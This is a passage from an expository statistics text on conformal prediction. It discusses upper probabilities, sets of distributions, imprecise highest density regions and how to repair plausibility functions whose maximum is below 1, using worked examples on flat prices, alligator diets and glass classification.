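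The case of one old observation shows why. Suppose that Y₁ and Y₂ are exchangeable and never tie, and that Y₂ exceeds Y₁ with probability 1/2 whatever the value of Y₁. For any t, the probability that Y₂ < Y₁ ≤ t is then half the probability that Y₁ ≤ t. By exchangeability, the probability that Y₁ < Y₂ ≤ t is the same. The sum of these two probabilities is the probability that both values are at most t, and it equals the probability that Y₁ ≤ t. So whenever Y₁ is at most t, Y₂ almost surely is too. This holds for every t, and also with Y₁ and Y₂ swapped, so the two values are almost surely equal, which contradicts the assumption that they never tie.

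The probability of 1/2 is correct on average over Y₁, which is all that conformal coverage requires, but it cannot be the correct conditional probability for every value of Y₁. An analyst who treats the ranks as beliefs given the data assumes more than coverage requires.

Datta and colleagues also object that conformal sets depend on how common different features are, even when the relation between features and response stays the same. In the flats example, the 90% margin is 25 thousand in a town where a fifth of the flats are penthouses and 40 thousand in a town where half are. The same claim about a particular studio therefore has different upper probabilities in the two towns, although studio prices have the same distribution in both. Datta and colleagues recommend a probability model for beliefs that the analyst will update or use in later calculations, with conformal prediction added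 as a final check on coverage.

This criticism applies most directly to interpreting the ranks as a single probability distribution, which Cella and Martin also reject. But their upper probabilities still depend on the mix of features, and the validity theorem does not provide a rule for updating them when the analyst learns something new about the response.

### Sets of probability distributions

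Upper probabilities also define a set of ordinary distributions, those that give every claim A no more than its upper probability. In the example, a distribution belongs to this set if it gives each conformal region a probability at least equal to that region's level: at least 2/5 between 5.10 and 6.90, at least 3/5 between 4.73 and 7.27, and at least 4/5 between 3.89 and 8.11.

*Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) shows that an analyst can recover the conformal region from this set of distributions. An imprecise highest density region is the smallest set of responses with lower probability 1−α, meaning that every distribution gives it at least that probability. At the 80% level, this region is [3.89, 8.11]. Removing any value from the interval would put a candidate with a plausibility of at least 2/5 in the complement,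 so the lower probability of what remained would be 3/5 or less.

The definition needs a small change when no set has a lower probability of exactly 1−α, as in the example, where no set has a lower probability of exactly 75%. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) instead require a lower probability of at least 1−α and prove the correspondence for split conformal classification.

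Caprio and colleagues also conclude that the set contains the true distribution. This doesn't follow from coverage. Coverage is an average over data sets, while the set depends on the analyst's one data set. If every response at x = 3 were 20, the true distribution would put no probability between 3.89 and 8.11, so it would not be in the set. If the set contained every possible exchangeable distribution, it could not exclude anything.

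The set can also be too wide for some decisions. In the example, up to 1/5 of the probability may lie anywhere on the line, so the set places no limit on the expected response. An insurer could not use it to bound the average claim without first assuming a maximum claim.

Caprio and colleagues illustrate another drawback with a classification example. An analyst sees outcome A 20 times, B 30 times and C 50 times, and uses a measure that gives rarer outcomes higher scores. The plausibilities are 21/101 for A, 51/101 for B and 1 for C. The set of distributions includes one that makes C certain, even though half the observations were not C. The observed frequencies of 20%, 30% and 50% are in the set but close to one of its corners, because the combined probability of A and B can be at most 51/101. An analyst who took the centre of the set as a best guess would therefore overstate the probability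 of C.

### Plausibility functions that stay below 1

If the largest plausibility is below 1, no probability distribution fits the bounds, because the set of all responses must have probability 1 but its upper probability would be smaller. A maximum below 1 is common in classification and can happen in regression with the quantile measure.

Cella and Martin compare two ways of making the largest plausibility equal 1, using data on the main food of 39 alligators. For a new alligator two metres long, the plausibilities are 0.6 for invertebrates, 0.5 for fish and 0.3 for other food. Dividing all three by 0.6 gives 1, 0.83 and 0.5, while raising only the largest to 1 gives 1, 0.5 and 0.3. Neither method lowers any plausibility, so both keep the coverage guarantee, but raising only the largest gives smaller prediction sets. When Cella and Martin predicted the type of glass fragments at the 95%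 level, both methods had 96% coverage, but the sets contained an average of 2.73 types when only the largest plausibility was raised and 3.07 when all were divided.

The coverage theorem holds for any symmetric measure, whether or not pl reaches 1, although Cella and Martin suggest that the unrepaired function can lose its coverage. The repair is necessary for the betting prices and the set of distributions, but not for coverage.

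Chau and colleagues use the version that raises one largest value to 1. They point out that this version discards the original maximum, called the credibility, which the analyst can report separately.

In classification, the resulting set of distributions can often show which predictions are more uncertain than others. In tests with image classifiers, several summaries of the full set of plausibilities were better than the size of a single prediction set at identifying predictions to reject.

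In split conformal regression, a summary that uses only the levels of the plausibility function, and not where on the line they occur, can be the same for every new observation. This happens when the held-out scores are all different and the possible scores at every x cover the whole range from the smallest held-out score upwards. With n held-out observations, the plausibility function then takes the same values, 1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), …, 1, at every x. Absolute and normalised residuals meet the condition on the range of scores, and the quantile measure does when its scores can go low enough at every x. With normalised residuals, for example, the summary is the same for a studio and a penthouse, even if the penthouse's price interval is five times as wide. To compare the uncertainty of the two predictions, the analyst has to compare the widths of the intervals in units of price.
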